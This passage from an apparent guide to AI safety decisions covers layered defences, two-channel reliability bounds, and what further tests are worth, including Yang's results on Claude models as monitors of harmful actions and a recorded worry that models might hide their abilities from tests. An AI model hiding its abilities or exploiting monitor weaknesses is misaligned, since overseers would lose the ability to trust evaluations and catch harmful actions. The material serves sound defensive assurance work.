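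They therefore treat diversity as one part of a layered defence, like the one used in nuclear power. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if it goes outside them. The safety argument depends on the shutdown system, which engineers can assure to a high standard. The limitation system needs less assurance because its main benefit is to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

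Layers that share an input can fail together. If a self-driving car's main system and its safety system use the same perception software, neither will brake for a pedestrian that the software misses. Separate sensors reduce this risk, but they can disagree. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting and killing her. The system kept changing her classification, from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and never correctly predicted her path. A team that uses two methods should decide in advance what to do when they disagree.

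Multiplying two probabilities is legitimate in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail at its critical task. If A fails on a share p_A of demands and B has probability p_B of being imperfect, the system fails on a random demand with probability at most p_A × p_B.

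The proof has two cases. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. So the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand that defeats A doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect. This reasoning doesn't work for two ordinary channels, because a difficult demand can make both more likely to fail.

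The idea came from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it is perfect, and its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. If the chance that it had a design fault were 1%, the bound for the pair would be one failure in 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious figure, which would double the bound in this example.

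The insurer could pair its chatbot with a few lines of code that put the emergency number at the top of every answer. Suppose clinicians agree that this would make any answer safe, and the team is 95% confident that the code never fails. If the chatbot alone gives a dangerous answer in 1 in 500 urgent conversations, the bound for the pair is 1 in 10,000, which matches the rate in the insurer's original claim. But this bound is an average of two very different cases, because no dangerous answers reach members if the code is perfect, while the rate could still be 1 in 500 if it is flawed. The team would also need to allow for common causes of failure, such as an app that doesn't display the top of a reply.

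### What one more test is worth

Eventually the team has to stop adding methods and decide whether to launch. Suppose the agency has finished its planned tests and thinks there is still a 10% chance of a serious fault, such as telling part-time workers they can't claim a benefit they are entitled to. Launching with the fault would cost $5 million in back payments and legal fees. Delaying the launch to find and fix any such fault would cost $300,000.

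Without further evidence, launching has an expected loss of $500,000 and delaying loses $300,000, so the agency should delay. It should launch only if the chance of a fault is below 6% ($300,000 / $5 million).

A supplier now offers a test that detects 80% of such faults and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no fault.

| Test result | Chance | Best decision | Contribution to expected loss |
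|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17% (8% real, 9% false) | Delay and fix | 17% × $300,000 = $51,000 |
| No alarm | 83% (including 2% with a missed fault) | Launch | 2% × $5 million = $100,000 |

The test cuts the expected loss from $300,000 to $151,000, so it is worth buying only if its price plus the cost of any delay is at most $149,000. A perfect test would cut the loss to $30,000 and be worth $270,000, so the agency can turn down any test that costs more than that without studying the details. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, also uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit, and then estimates what the specific pilot could reveal.

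Now suppose the test detects only 40% of faults in the field. If it raises no alarm, the chance of a fault is still 6.9%, which is above the 6% limit. The agency would therefore delay whether or not the test raised an alarm, and a test has value only if its result could change the decision. In this example, the detection rate has to be above about 48% for the test to be worth anything, and each further ten percentage points add $47,000 to its value.

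The $149,000 also assumes that managers follow the result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss if people make the best use of the information, and notes that they may not. If the agency's managers ignored one alarm in four and launched anyway, the test would be worth only about $62,000.

Sometimes engineers can't act on results as fast as they arrive. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation is valuable only when a repair depends on it. In the deployment it studied, new findings arrived every fortnight, but the live system changed only three times in five months. The firm may have had more findings than it could use, although bundling many repairs into each release would produce the same pattern.

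The overlap between methods also affects how much a second test is worth. If the first test raises no alarm, the chance of a fault falls to 2.4%. A second test with the same error rates is then worth about $61,000 if the two tests' misses are independent, about $16,000 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and nothing if the second test misses exactly the same faults as the first.

Teams often stop testing when their estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from UK AISI that does this automatically. In nine trials of about 2,000 runs each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs while changing the scores very little. The precision a team needs depends on the decision. If the assistant has to answer 90% of 2,000 questions correctly, it has failed after 201 wrong answers, and the team can stop even if the exact score is still uncertain.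 But an estimate to within 2.5 percentage points, as in those trials, is far too rough to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are harmful.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The sceptic's objection to weights applies here too. Nobody measured the 10% chance of a fault, and the $5 million is partly a guess.

The agency can work out how wrong its guesses would have to be to change its choice. With the other figures fixed, the test could change the launch decision if the chance of a fault is between about 0.8% and 22%. At $60,000, the test would be worth buying if the chance is between about 2.4% and 17%, so a manager who thinks it is 5% and another who thinks it is 15% can still agree to buy the test. The test is worth most, about $197,000, if the chance is 6%, because the agency then has no reason to prefer launching or delaying.

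With a 10% chance of a fault, the break-even values for the loss are about $640,000 and $12.5 million, and the test is useful only between them. Below that range, the agency would launch even after an alarm. Above it, the agency wouldn't launch even after a clean result, because the test misses a fifth of faults, so it needs a better test or a safer design.

This approach works less well if several guesses are wrong in the same direction. A team that is eager to launch may underestimate the chance of a fault and overestimate the test's detection rate. The agency can ask people who don't benefit from an early launch to set the ranges. Ranges also can't account for a type of fault that nobody has imagined. If some plausible values favour buying the test and others don't, the calculation can't settle whether to buy it, but it does show which guess the agency most needs to improve.

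### What to record and when to reopen the choice

The agency should add to the usual trade study record a list of which faults each method missed, as well as the miss rates, so that a later team can work out how a new method would overlap with the old ones. The record should also include the range for each probability, who supplied it, the break-even values, and any tests the agency decided not to buy.

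The record should include the versions of the assistant's model and any models inside the monitors. Yang requested one Claude model as a monitor and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model name attached to each response. The agency should therefore save that name with every response.

Some doubts can't be expressed as numbers. A sample decision record in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has headings for what the group still doesn't understand and for any unease about the decision. One entry records the worry that if models can hide their abilities from tests, people will eventually have to decide while still uncertain about safety.

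The record should also say which events would reopen the choice, and who is responsible for noticing them.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, in the assistant or a monitor | Detection rates, false alarm rates, joint misses | Run every method on the planted faults again |
| New use or much heavier use | Chance of a fault, size of the loss, reviewers' capacity | Test on the new cases and recalculate the losses |
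| Changed law | Constraints | Screen all the options again, including those the team dropped |
| Incident or near miss | Chance of a fault, detection rates of the methods that missed it | Investigate, then compare the new chance with the break-even value |

A new model version can change a monitor's results a lot. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Its successor, Sonnet 5, missed 95 and wrongly flagged four. A team that upgraded without retesting would see far fewer false alarms and might not notice that the monitor was missing more than four times as many harmful actions.

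Heavier use can make a control inadequate even if nothing else changes. In an invented example from Srivastava, 1% of an AI system's actions are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 actions a day, the expected loss is $219,000 even with no control. At 1,644 a day, the company has to stop about 75% of the unsafe actions, but its reviewers can check only 600 actions a day and would stop 31% of the unsafe ones. Srivastava also sets a policy that tests of controls expire after 180 days, so the company has to retest even if nobody reports a change.

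After an incident, the agency could follow the example of commercial aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines report incidents promptly and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. They cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the aircraft keep flying and some repairs are imperfect.

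A single complaint can change the agency's decision. Suppose the agency launched the assistant after a clean test, with a 2.4% chance of a serious fault, and then receives a complaint that is five times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. The chance of a fault rises to about 11%. If the costs haven't changed, the limit is still 6%, so the agency should take the assistant offline and fix it. The staff who handle complaints will know to do this only if someone has told them the limit in advance.
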